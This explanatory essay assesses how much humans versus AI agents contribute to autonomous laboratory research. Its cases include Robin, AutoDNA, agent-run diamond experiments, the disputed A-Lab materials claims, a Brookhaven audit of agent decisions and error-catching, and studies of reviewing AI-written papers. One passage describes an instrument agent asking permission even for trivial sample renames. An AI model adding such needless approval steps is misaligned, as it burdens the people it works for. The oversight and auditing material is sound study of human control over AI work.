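Whether KIRA6 counts as a success also depends on how people judge success. The usual measure of a drug's strength is the concentration that halves cell growth, so a lower number means a stronger drug. For KIRA6 it was 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia cell line and 180 in the non-cancerous control cells, an 18-fold difference that Gottweis and colleagues present as promising. In the other three leukaemia lines it was 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The drug was therefore weaker against the cancer than against the control cells in two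 of the four lines, and nearly ten times weaker in one of them. Gottweis and colleagues report all of these figures and suggest that the drug works best against the most primitive leukaemia cells. Someone who had decided beforehand that a good drug must work on most of the lines would have called KIRA6 a failure.

The Chalmers system in Sweden worked on a question whose form was fixed in advance. It searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and produced 1,933 hypotheses, most of which linked an amino acid to resistance to some chemical. A language model designed the experiments within limits that people had written down. People mixed stock solutions, carried some plates between machines, moved data on and off computers with no network connection, and reviewed each proposed experiment for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say the system needs no intellectual input from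 people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations".

That exception is quite large, because the scope limited the answer to yeast and to substances the laboratory could handle. In one follow-up, a statistical model ranked the compounds that might protect yeast from formic acid, and the experiment used the highest-ranked one that was available locally, aminoadipate. It partially protected the yeast. As with Robin's beads, what the laboratory had in stock partly determined what the scientists found out.

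For the protein runs, the companies chose cost as the measure, and the model then optimized for it. A different target, such as the purest protein or the recipe that varies least from day to day, would have led the same model to different mixtures. People still handled the reagents.

The AutoDNA team gave its system tasks whose answers they could check. 中村 reports that in one, AutoDNA wrote a sentence into DNA and read it back without error, which took 11,382 instrument operations. Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu* reports that in another, it found a cancer mutation that clinical tests had already identified. These are sensible tests of whether a machine can run a long experiment, because an error at any step would probably show in the answer. They are weaker evidence that it can discover something, since the researchers already knew what a correct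 result would be.

### Choices that no person reviewed beforehand

Human involvement in these discoveries does not show that people made all the important choices. Zhu and Cai warn against "treating every human intervention as evidence that the system is not agentic", and against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. A supervisor who sets a doctoral student's topic and budget limits the student's choices, but the thesis is still the student's work.

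AI systems can make too many choices for people to review each one. Spending one minute on each of the 36,000 protein reactions would have taken a scientist 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks. In practice, people could check the goal, the limits and the outcome. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* describes how AutoDNA's agents likewise search the literature, choose reagents, write the instrument code, analyse the results and adjust the next steps based on them. People restock the reagents and maintain the machines.

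Mansouri and colleagues let their agents decide the most. Their diamond contains defects where a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap in the crystal. Each defect has a spin, which behaves like a tiny magnet. Microwave pulses can turn the spin, and a laser reads its state. The spins don't all respond alike, so predicting their response to a series of pulses requires calibration. The agents looked for the smallest number of calibration settings needed to predict the average response to every sequence of up to *L* pulses. The proposal they started from showed that 8*L*² + 6*L* + 1 settings are enough, or 91 for three pulses. The principal-investigator agent proved that the minimum is *L*² + 1, or 10 for three pulses.

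People had not suggested this question, but they had told the idea-generating agents to find a theoretical problem in information science that depended on physics and could be tested with the diamond apparatus. Over about 30 hours, the principal-investigator agent rejected 75 proposals and accepted none from the first 17 batches. Most ideas were already known, illogical, trivial or impossible to test. A manager agent found that a few recurring ideas accounted for 52 of 56 new proposals and barred those ideas, after which the proposals became more varied.

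The principal-investigator agent also rejected the first design for an experiment to test the new rule, because ordinary interpolation between the calibration points would have made the same predictions. In the new design, the two predictions differed. The agents fixed the criteria for success before taking data. The first main run met all ten accuracy criteria but failed two control measurements, so the agent ruled it inconclusive. The experimentalist agent found that the signal had drifted upwards during the morning, with a step of 2.9% at 11:48, when somebody in the laboratory switched on the room lights. The agents changed the measuring procedure, kept the same criteria and ran the experiment again for six hours. This time it passed everything. The measured value was 40.0 ± 0.4, against predictions of 39.7 from the new rule and zero from interpolation.

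Mansouri and colleagues do not describe a person approving the question, the design or the verdict. People set the voltage and power limits that a safety agent used to check the experiment. The agents ran controls and, as human researchers don't always do, accepted the control results even though every other reading pointed to the result they were testing for.

Some of the credit still belongs to the people who wrote the instructions. They defined the agents' roles, told them to assess novelty and testability, and kept out ideas that earlier projects had explored. Mansouri and colleagues have published the software with template prompts but not the prompts they used, so a reader can't tell how strongly those prompts pushed the agents to reject weak work. The principal-investigator agent never saw the raw photon counts, which stayed on the instrument computer, and judged the runs from the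 experimentalist agent's reports. It depended on a spokesman, much as the meeting at Brest depended on three researchers for news of the scallops. The statement of contributions credits one of the human researchers with analysing the data and drafting the manuscript, while the disclosure on AI use lists analysis and drafting among the agents' tasks. Perhaps people analysed how the agents behaved and the agents analysed the diamond, but the statements do not distinguish between these kinds of analysis.

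Co-Scientist's best-known result also came without guidance towards the answer. Researchers asked how a certain kind of mobile DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, ends up in so many species of bacteria. They had found in the laboratory that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts, but had not yet published this. Given little background information, Co-Scientist ranked the same answer first in two days. If the account is complete, nobody can have steered the ranking by reacting to drafts. But the people who set the question knew that it had an answer worth finding, and in ordinary research finding such a question can take years.

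### How far to trust a case report

Researchers choose which of their projects to write up. FutureHouse also had Robin propose treatments for ten other diseases, including coeliac disease and glaucoma, and the preprint lists ten candidates for each without laboratory results, so ripasudil might be typical of what Robin produces or the best it will ever find. Mansouri and colleagues mention earlier projects only because their agents had to avoid those ideas. Readers can't tell from one successful study how many others ended without a result. Zhu and Cai note more generally that one completed run shows that something is possible but is little evidence of how often it would work.

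The Chalmers paper is more informative here because it lists all nine hypotheses the researchers evaluated, including those that failed. The effect on the yeast went in the predicted direction for three of them. For the other six, it went in the opposite direction or was too small to be conclusive. That is a respectable record for guesses about little-studied interactions, but the paper's title, which refers to generating and validating discoveries, could suggest more success.

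Success rates also need a baseline. Suppose that one in five drugs on a list would slow leukaemia cells at the doses used. Five drugs picked at random would then include at least one success about two times in three, and three drugs would do so about half the time. One success out of three, as with KIRA6, would therefore be weak evidence that the system chooses well. Three or more successes out of five would happen by luck only about once in seventeen attempts. Interpreting the results requires knowing the real rate, which a laboratory could estimate by testing some random drugs from the same list. Testing a few of the 25 candidates that the oncologists rejected would show how much their judgement added.

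People's work can go missing from these papers as well. Ghareeb and colleagues write that they explored the wording of Finch's instructions thoroughly and that Finch relies heavily on specialists to write good prompts, but they don't report how many hours or failed attempts this took. Authors writing about an AI system also have a reason to play down such help, because the system looks more impressive if people did less. FutureHouse, Google and OpenAI were all reporting on systems they develop themselves. Someone with no stake in the system could recheck the data, as outside chemists did with the A-Lab's claims of new materials.

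## The disputed materials claims of the A-Lab

In November 2023 the group that runs the A-Lab in Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed this, and in January 2026 the group corrected the paper. Both sides published enough detail for an outsider to trace who made which choice.

### From a database to a powder

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals whose properties researchers have calculated from quantum mechanics. Some entries describe crystals that people have made. Others are labelled "theoretical", meaning they have no match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard catalogue of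 known crystals.

The group kept theoretical entries that the calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so, and left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. A program then removed any composition that appeared in a handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from about 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to be stable in air. The group picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

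For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it, based on how similar materials are made. A second model proposed a furnace temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with x-rays. If the target made up more than half of the product, the lab counted the attempt as a success. If not, another program worked out which intermediate compounds had formed and looked for a recipe that avoided them.

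This last program sometimes worked well. The first recipes for CaFe2P2O9 (a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen) produced two intermediates that had little tendency to react further. The program found a route through a different intermediate that had almost ten times as much energy left to release, and CaFe2P2O9 then made up 75% of the sample.

### Reading the powder with x-rays

A crystal consists of atoms in evenly spaced layers. When x-rays reflect from successive layers, the reflections reinforce each other only at certain angles, where the ray from the deeper layer has travelled exactly one wavelength further (or two, or three). For one wavelength the rule is

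wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin(angle)

At most other angles the reflections cancel. A powder contains tiny crystals facing every way, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the layers, and their heights depend on which atoms are in the layers, because atoms with more electrons scatter x-rays more strongly.

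Chemists cannot simply read a structure off these peaks. They usually use Rietveld refinement, named after the Dutch crystallographer Hugo Rietveld, which starts from a guess. The analyst loads one or more candidate structures, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts quantities such as the layer spacing, the width of the peaks and the share of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common score for the remaining difference is

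R = √( Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)² )

The sums run over all the measured angles, and *w* gives noisier points less weight. A perfect fit scores zero. But the method compares only the structures somebody has loaded, so a good score for one candidate doesn't rule out another that fits just as well.

The A-Lab used two programs to analyse its diffraction patterns. The first, a neural network trained on simulated patterns, identified the compounds that were probably present. The second carried out the refinement, and had learned which quantities to adjust by being rewarded for lowering the score. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report that they trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of the same compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two known powders. Each of those powders contains only one metal, so the test couldn't show how the program handles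 crystals in which two metals can swap places. When the automated fit was poor, people analysed the pattern themselves.

### Four kinds of error

The group reported that the lab had made 41 of its 58 target materials, a success rate of 71%. People then reground or reheated some of the failed samples by hand, which produced two more targets. The group wrote that 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier reports "to the best of our knowledge". In the paper's closing section, it left out that qualifier and described the lab as making more than two new materials a day.

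Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after publication. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then offered to work on a fuller critique with him. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), covers all 43 compounds. The critics traced the published plots with software and refitted them, rather than working from the raw measurements, and they do not claim their fits are definitive.

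A critique of the A-Lab's results found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes, and several errors in some of them.

| Error | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The group fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| The prediction has metals in a fixed order, with no evidence for that order and a known disordered version | 24 |
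| The compound is what the group said, but others had already reported it | 3 |

The third error is about disorder, which is very common in inorganic crystals. Two metals of similar size and charge often share the same positions at random. A chemist can describe such a position as three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, but standard quantum calculations require whole atoms in definite places. Methods for approximating disorder exist, but many take a lot of computation or are unreliable, and the Materials Project does not use them. Its entries therefore put the metals in a fixed arrangement. If chemists know only the disordered material, the ordered version has no match in the catalogue and looks new.

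Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the 43 claimed successes were probably known disordered materials. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but other researchers had already published all three. One was CaFe2P2O9, the only one of the 43 in which Leeman and colleagues found no significant problem. Mineralogists had described it as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab group had submitted its paper. By the critics' count, the lab had succeeded with 3 of 58 targets, or 5%, and had discovered no new materials.

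### Mg3NiO4

The dispute over one compound, Mg3NiO4, concerns how its metal atoms are arranged. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating in a cubic grid. In the predicted crystal, nickel sits at the corners of each cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In ordinary mixtures of the two oxides, the metals occupy these positions at random.

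The cube's edge measured 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Laboratory x-ray machines often use copper radiation, which has a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms. The rule gives

sin(angle) = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183

so the angle is 10.6°. Chemists plot twice the angle, which puts the peak at 21.1°. But halfway between these layers lies another layer, whose reflection is exactly out of step. If the metals are mixed at random, the two layers reflect equally and cancel, and no peak appears. In the predicted crystal, the metals in one layer are half nickel and half magnesium, and those in the next are all magnesium. Nickel reflects more strongly, so the cancellation is incomplete and there should be a peak at 21.1°.

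The measured pattern has no peak there. The structure file that the A-Lab group supplied with its paper also has the metals mixed at random, although the paper presented the compound as the predicted one.

The same measurement shows how much nickel the sample contained, because the cube shrinks steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. Its edge is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's edge of 4.203 is 26% of the way from the first to the second, and the formula calls for 25%. The group had therefore made a powder of the intended composition, but it was one of a series of mixtures that chemists have studied for decades. The paper's supplement now cites a 1992 study that covers this mixture. People had also helped the A-Lab make the powder by grinding the sample again and returning it to the furnace.

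Chemists cannot always distinguish ordered crystals from disordered ones with X-rays. In Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, the metals that could be ordered or mixed are tin, with 50 electrons, and antimony, with 51, so the two forms give almost identical patterns. The disordered form was described in 1986. Leeman and colleagues could fit the A-Lab's pattern with this known compound and some tin oxide, and argued that a known material should be preferred to an unknown one when both explain the data. That is a good reason not to announce a discovery, though it doesn't prove that the ordered crystal was absent.

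### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab paper's two senior authors, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he added evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He conceded that a person could do better refinements, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. His reply answers the complaint about poor fits better than the one about novelty. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved publication in a leading journal. She also thought a knowledgeable person would have to check the results until programs could account for mixed sites.

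Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published *Author Correction* more than two years after the paper. They removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because they had included it in the training data by mistake, which left 57 targets and 40 reported successes. The group also refitted the patterns by hand, and reviewers chosen by the journal assessed the new analysis. It supported 36 of the 40 successes and was inconclusive on the other four, so the success rate is now 63%.

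The group also wrote that "novel" had been open to misinterpretation, and had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". The original paper described the targets as new to the lab, but in the same sentence it claimed that most of them had never been reported anywhere, which readers had not misunderstood. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected the "new to the A-Lab" defence in 2024, arguing that it left the title and abstract highly misleading.

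The paper is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, with "inorganic" replacing "novel". In the abstract, "materials synthesis" has replaced "materials discovery". The claim about 52 unreported targets has been removed, and the methods section now includes a statement that many targets have earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions.

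The corrected supplement lists earlier reports for 44 of the 57 targets, which supports the critics. The group had reported making 38 of those 44, counting the two that people finished by hand, but only 4 of the 13 with no earlier report. Leeman and colleagues had judged the fits for three of those four too poor to be evidence. The fourth, CaNi(PO3)4, should give almost the same x-ray pattern as a known nickel compound.

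The two sides have moved closer on method. In the new analysis, the group checked whether any known compound could explain the peaks as well as the target did, as the critics had asked. The two sides still disagree on two points about what counts as a successful synthesis. Szymanski and colleagues count either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order affects properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. They also consider it unusual in their field to call a sample a success when barely half of it is the target, since impurities make it hard to measure what the target contains.

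Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the A-Lab's definitions. For Ba2ZrSnO6, the critics' best fit was a mixture of four known compounds, two of them unreacted ingredients. The disordered version of the target made up 21% of the mixture, below the A-Lab's threshold of 50%.

### Who decided what counted as new

In the TRF case, "might" disappeared as other scientists came to rely on the claim. In the A-Lab paper, the authors themselves dropped the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge" between the results and the conclusion, and the correction put a stronger one back. The original claim is harder to remove everywhere, and the copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a one-sentence summary that credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

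The experimenter's regress applies to part of the dispute. Nobody had a sample of ordered Mg3NiO4 to test the software on, so the only sign that it could identify the compound was that it reported finding it. But the group could have used calibration, as Allan Franklin recommended, by running the programs on powders that chemists already knew to be disordered. That would probably have exposed the problem with Mg3NiO4, where the missing peak is easy to see. For tin and antimony it would have shown only that x-rays cannot distinguish the two versions, so the chemists would have needed another kind of measurement.

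Programs chose the recipes and did the first analysis of each pattern, but people decided that the results were discoveries. According to the original paper's methods section, when the automated fit was poor and the group suspected disorder, it refitted the pattern with a disordered structure and still counted the synthesis as a success. These were warning signs, since the group had noticed disorder in some samples and knew that its software had trouble with them. It apparently did not notice how many of the disordered materials were already known. The 3.9% fault rate in the supplement covers breakdowns such as a robot arm dropping an object, but not wrongly identified powders.

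The authors could have overruled the software at any time before publication, and *Nature*'s reviewers could have asked them to. Palgrave could do neither, but he knew how often metals mix in such crystals, and he could examine the patterns because the group had published them. He still needed the authors and the journal to change the paper.

Both people and databases determined which materials counted as "new". The group chose the rule that a target must be missing from certain sources, and a program applied it. The Materials Project's designers had earlier chosen to represent every crystal as ordered, which made known mixtures appear to be missing. The pipeline therefore treated ordinary magnesium–nickel oxide as a new material without anyone having to decide that it was one.

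The same problem has arisen outside Berkeley. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI model that proposes new crystals, predicted the compound TaCr2O6, and chemists then made it in a disordered form. Juelsholt found in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in the model's training data. A catalogue that handled disorder properly would catch many such cases, but someone would still have to decide how different two mixtures must be to count as separate materials. Leeman and colleagues note that chemists in different fields disagree on this, for example on whether silicon with a trace of another element is a new material.

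## Records of who proposed, decided and corrected

Outside chemists could re-examine the A-Lab's results because the group had published its x-ray patterns. The paper contains no comparable record of the discussions in which the group came to count disordered powders as successes. A provenance record is a log of who proposed, decided, did and corrected what during a piece of research. Laboratories have rarely kept one because people settle so much by talking. AI agents communicate in writing, so a team that includes them produces much of the log as a by-product, though someone still has to keep and interpret it.

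### Three sessions at a beamline

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, did this for experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory's synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off very bright x-rays. Scientists use the x-rays at stations called beamlines. The main sample was a film of tiny rods that lie flat in layers in some places and stand upright in a hexagonal pattern in others. The team wanted to map these regions one spot at a time, with a beam 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres wide.

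A statistical program chose each spot to measure. In the second session, it first looked for the brightest place on the film using the score from the furnace example, an estimate plus *k* times the uncertainty. The scientist then asked for a rule that finds the edge of a region by favoring uncertain spots where the estimate changes steeply. The first measurement under the new rule came 21 minutes after the request.

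Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and adjusted the software around this program. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and divided the work among four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the x-ray images, looked after the statistical program and drew live maps. One scientist guided them through three sessions, held weeks apart and totalling more than 50 active hours. Luthra and colleagues kept all 4,794 messages, including those between agents.

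Experiments of this kind usually need three experts, in measurement, analysis and optimization, and setting up a basic one at this beamline used to take about six hours. With the agents, one scientist did it in about two hours, but without the two other experts, who might have noticed a mistake.

### From messages to decisions

A message can contain several proposals and a correction, or nothing except "done". Luthra and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, break the messages down in stages. It first labelled each message by its purpose, without seeing who had sent it. It then went through the promising messages twice and listed four kinds of event:

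- an idea, which is a proposed course of action
- a decision to take an action, put it off or reject it
- a finding, which is a result that the message establishes
- a correction, which shows that an earlier claim or action was wrong

An event stayed on the list if both passes found it, or if one pass found it and two out of three further checks confirmed it. An instruction that raised something new counted as both an idea and a decision. When an agent passed on an idea, the credit stayed with whoever had raised it first.

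The model then linked decisions to the ideas they took up, and corrections to the original mistake and to the message that reported the repair. It also linked decisions to agents' code changes, since the transcripts contained the old and new text of each edit. In total it found 1,596 ideas, 1,633 decisions, 1,220 findings and 392 corrections.

In one chain of links from the second session, the scientist noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak. The lead agent agreed and asked the analysis agent to plot the curve over its neighbours. The analysis agent's first script missed the peak, so the agent looked at the plot as an image, saw roughly where the peak was, and wrote a second script that located it. The peak was real and probably came from a separate local arrangement of the rods, and the team used it to steer later measurements. The finding might appear in a paper about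 the rods only as "we observed an additional peak".

These counts don't include the choices of where to measure. The statistical program passed its requests to the instrument through small text files, so hundreds of those choices apparently never became messages.

### What the scientist's share depends on

The table gives each participant's share of several things that one might count, as the range across the three sessions.

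| What is counted | Scientist | Lead agent | Specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written | under 1% | 74–86% | 14–25% |
| Messages sent | 16–19% | 67–72% | 11–17% |
| Ideas proposed | 20–21% | 49–57% | 22–31% |
| Decisions made | 31–38% | 53–58% | 8–11% |
| Other participants' ideas decided | 51–55% | 35–44% | 5–10% |
| Errors introduced | 5–6% | 45–61% | 28–40% |
| Errors caught | 9–20% | 41–48% | 33–51% |

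The scientist wrote only about 18,000 of the 6.6 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. This share may understate the scientist's role, because an order to change the whole aim of the experiment may take ten words, while an agent's account of carrying it out may take a thousand.

The scientist's share of the ideas depends on whether one counts messages or individual proposals. The scientist wrote 58–72% of the messages written mainly to propose an idea, but made only about a fifth of the proposals. In the third session, the lead agent wrote only 42 such messages but made 283 proposals, because it scattered suggestions through long messages about other things. Many of these proposals were probably small, and the audit counts a suggestion about a file the same as a suggestion about the physics.

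The lead agent made the most decisions overall, but excluding the decisions participants made on their own ideas, the scientist made slightly more than half. This is the best evidence in the audit that the scientist was in charge, since it resembles what a supervisor does with other people's suggestions. But the count includes trivial decisions. The agent that ran the instrument was so cautious that it asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly, and each approval counted as a decision about someone else's idea.

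The scientist's ideas also led to a change in the code more often (48–61%, compared with 36–45% for the lead agent and 25–30% for the specialists). But many of the scientist's ideas were instructions to agents whose job was to follow them, so the rate would probably be high even if the ideas were no better than the agents' own.

None of these counts measures the scientist's power to overrule the agents. The scientist could cut them off from the beamline by closing one program and could interrupt the motors by hand. If the scientist never needs to use such a power, it leaves no trace in the messages, though it may be the most important form of control in the experiment.

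### Who caught the mistakes

The lead agent sent the most messages and, unsurprisingly, introduced the most errors, many of which it caught itself. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in making, finding or repairing the mistake, and 40–55% involved more than one AI agent. In the second session the lead agent had a smaller working memory, and the software compressed its record of the conversation 21 times. The scientist caught only 9% of the errors in that session. The specialists caught 51%, and often corrected what the lead agent had said about their own programs.

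Across the three sessions, the scientist introduced 21 of the errors, such as naming the wrong data folder and giving a value that was off by a factor of ten. Agents caught 19 of them.

The errors the scientist caught were often of a different kind. In one case, the measurements had drifted towards the upright rods when they were supposed to follow the flat ones. In another, the software had assigned a direction to rods in places where the data showed no valid peak. Both times the code had run without reporting an error, and the fault showed only in the output.

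The clearest example comes from the third session. The team had set the minimum step, the shortest distance the program may leave between two measured positions, to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw on the live map that the measured positions still fell on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, as though the setting had never changed. The specialist that looked after the statistical program found and corrected the fault in its code.

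The lead agent had correctly confirmed the value of the setting but had not checked whether it had any effect. The error probably did little harm, because the beam was at least twice as wide as the grid spacing. The scientist could see it only because one of the agents was mapping the positions as the data came in. A few lines of code comparing the actual spacing with the setting would also have caught it. Luthra and colleagues suggest that laboratories use fixed checks like this for routine matters and reserve people's attention for judgements about the science.

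The table can't show how many errors everybody missed, since an error is recorded only when someone corrects it. All five agents ran on the same model and may have shared blind spots that only the scientist could have noticed. The log also misses some of the scientist's checking, because someone who studies a map for ten minutes and finds nothing wrong writes no message about it.

### How far the raters agreed

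The AI model that did the labelling came from the same company as the agents it labelled, so Luthra and colleagues had two OpenAI models and two people repeat parts of the work. The two people appear in the paper as "ET" and "GL", initials that match those of two of its authors.

To compare raters, the team used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people who label at random will sometimes agree. It is

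κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, the two people read 51 messages and judged whether each contained real interpretation or only passed something on. One said yes to 65% of them and the other to 49%. By chance they would both say yes 0.65 × 0.49 = 32% of the time and both say no 0.35 × 0.51 = 18% of the time, or 50% altogether. They actually agreed on 69%, so κ = (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.38, which is only fair agreement.

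The pipeline's model labelled 90% of the same messages "yes". It followed the written rule, which counts any interpretation, whereas the two people tended to judge by what the message was mostly about. The paper's headline figure that 61–67% of messages involved interpretation or judgement is therefore quite fragile, and Luthra and colleagues call it approximate. The two people also agreed only moderately (κ = 0.47) on the main purpose of a message. On that question, the OpenAI models agreed with the Claude model (κ around 0.7) more closely than any of the people did. But AI raters may interpret messages in similar ways, so their agreement with one another is weaker support than it looks.

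The findings about decisions and corrections are more robust. Between 42% and 52% of decisions drew on another participant's idea or evidence, and this fell to 37–46% when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains of events that both OpenAI models accepted. The share of corrections that involved several participants barely changed. A person accepted 18 of the 21 correction chains they checked, but only 8 of the 13 decision chains. If people rejected decision chains at that rate throughout, the share of decisions that drew on others would fall further, but 13 chains are too few to estimate by how much.

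The larger limit is that the audit covers one scientist, one beamline and one set of agents. A less experienced scientist might never have questioned the grid, and a more suspicious one might have made far more of the decisions. Luthra and colleagues also built the system they audited. They have published their definitions, their prompts and a cleaned-up excerpt of the second session's record, but outsiders must request the full data, and the laboratory's security rules may prevent its release.

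### Lines of code and changes to code

Companies that use AI to develop AI publish figures with the same ambiguity. Press reports on Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) give two that seem to conflict. AI wrote more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute directly. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* reports that the remaining 11.9% had very little human involvement. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that this share rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and that people checked every change before release.

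Both figures can be true because one counts lines and the other counts changes. Suppose a team makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. Agents write 12 of the changes alone and 72 lines of each of the other 88. They write 1,200 + 6,336 = 7,536 of the 10,000 lines, or 75%, while people contribute to 88% of the changes. People also read all 100 changes before release, so by that measure the human share is 100%.

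The 88% figure is the closer of the two to what the Brookhaven audit calls deciding, but it counts as steering both an engineer rewriting half of a change and one telling the agent to try again. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures, which would at least distinguish a minute of steering from a day of it. The Brookhaven logs could support a finer distinction because they contain what the person said.

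Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has dismissed the 75% figure that the company gave in April for its new code. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* quotes him calling it "meaningless", on the grounds that AI now influences every part of the code. He also said that rollbacks, in which engineers restore an earlier version after a fault, had fallen by a third. The number of rollbacks is worth following because each one is a clear case of engineers noticing a fault and overruling a change. Pichai takes the fall as a sign of better code, but it could also mean that engineers notice fewer faults.

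Luthra and colleagues cite other studies of human–AI teams that address this problem. Upasana Biswas and colleagues showed that a team's final performance does not reveal how its members contributed or depended on one another. Eunsu Kim and colleagues examined long exchanges and distinguished the high-level direction that people gave from the AI's lower-level contributions. Luthra and colleagues also cite evidence that auditors find faults in AI-run research much more easily from full logs than from finished papers.

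### Reasons that nobody saved

Most laboratories have no messages to audit, only the files their instruments saved. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of the decision-making they could recover from such files. They took about 118,000 records that one atomic force microscope had saved between 2023 and 2026. This kind of microscope scans a surface with a very fine tip on a flexible arm, and the person or program running it must keep adjusting how hard the tip presses and how fast it moves.

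From the times, positions and settings in the files, Kalinin and colleagues could tell when an operator had zoomed in, moved to another place or taken the same image again. In the sessions that people seemed to have run by hand, the most time-consuming habit was the retry, a repeat of the same image with different settings. Retries made up 19% of the measurements but took 32% of the measuring time. Each one means that a person or a program judged the previous image inadequate. The files contain both images and their settings but not what was wrong with the first image. The tip might have been worn, or the operator might have wanted a sharper view of one feature.

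The files did not even record whether a person or a program was in control. About half of the measuring time fell outside the hours from eight in the morning to six in the evening, which suggests that programs did much of the work. Kalinin and colleagues had to infer who was in control from the timing of the measurements, since a program measures at regular intervals while people pause for uneven lengths of time to look and think. They counted a session as automatic if at least half of its measurements belonged to long regular runs and the settings seldom changed. This separates steady work from unsteady work fairly well, but an AI agent that stops to reason between measurements could easily be mistaken for a person.

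Operators had not saved their previews or many of their failed attempts. Kalinin and colleagues could match only about a fifth of the records to a material, because the rest contained no information identifying one.

Kalinin and colleagues propose that instruments keep a decision record during the work. For an AI system, it would include the goal, the evidence, the options considered, the choice, any human override and the outcome. People would have to explain only the choices that matter, such as why they picked a region or stopped an experiment, and not every adjustment. Kalinin and colleagues also want to count decisions separately from actions. For example, one of their own sessions contains 671 recorded events, which form 215 rounds of looking, intervening and looking again. All of them followed a single policy that never changed, so somebody may have made only one important decision,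 before the session began.

Members of the same group have built something close to this, a microscope workflow that writes a folder for every decision as it happens (Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*). One file in the folder holds the information the deciding agent received, and another holds the action it chose, with its stated understanding of the situation, its open questions and its reasoning.

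Like the catalyst agent's report, this reasoning still has to be checked. The first file makes that easier because a reader can compare the agent's reasons with what it received. If the agent writes that it moved because the last three scans were noisy, but the file shows that it received only one, the stated reason cannot be right. A reader can't make this comparison for a scientist who changed a setting in 2023 and saved only the image.

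## Tests of whether errors in AI-produced research are caught

A journal's reviewers usually get the manuscript and sometimes the code, but not the record of what an agent did. Researchers have begun to measure how many faults a checker finds and how much that depends on what the checker can see. Three of these studies, all cited by Luthra and colleagues, concern research that agents can do entirely on a computer. In each, AI models did much of the checking as well as the research.

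### Scores that could not be true

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source programs that write machine-learning papers from start to finish. The test used an invented task that could not have appeared in either program's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the right label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a row might need exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place to be labelled "accept".

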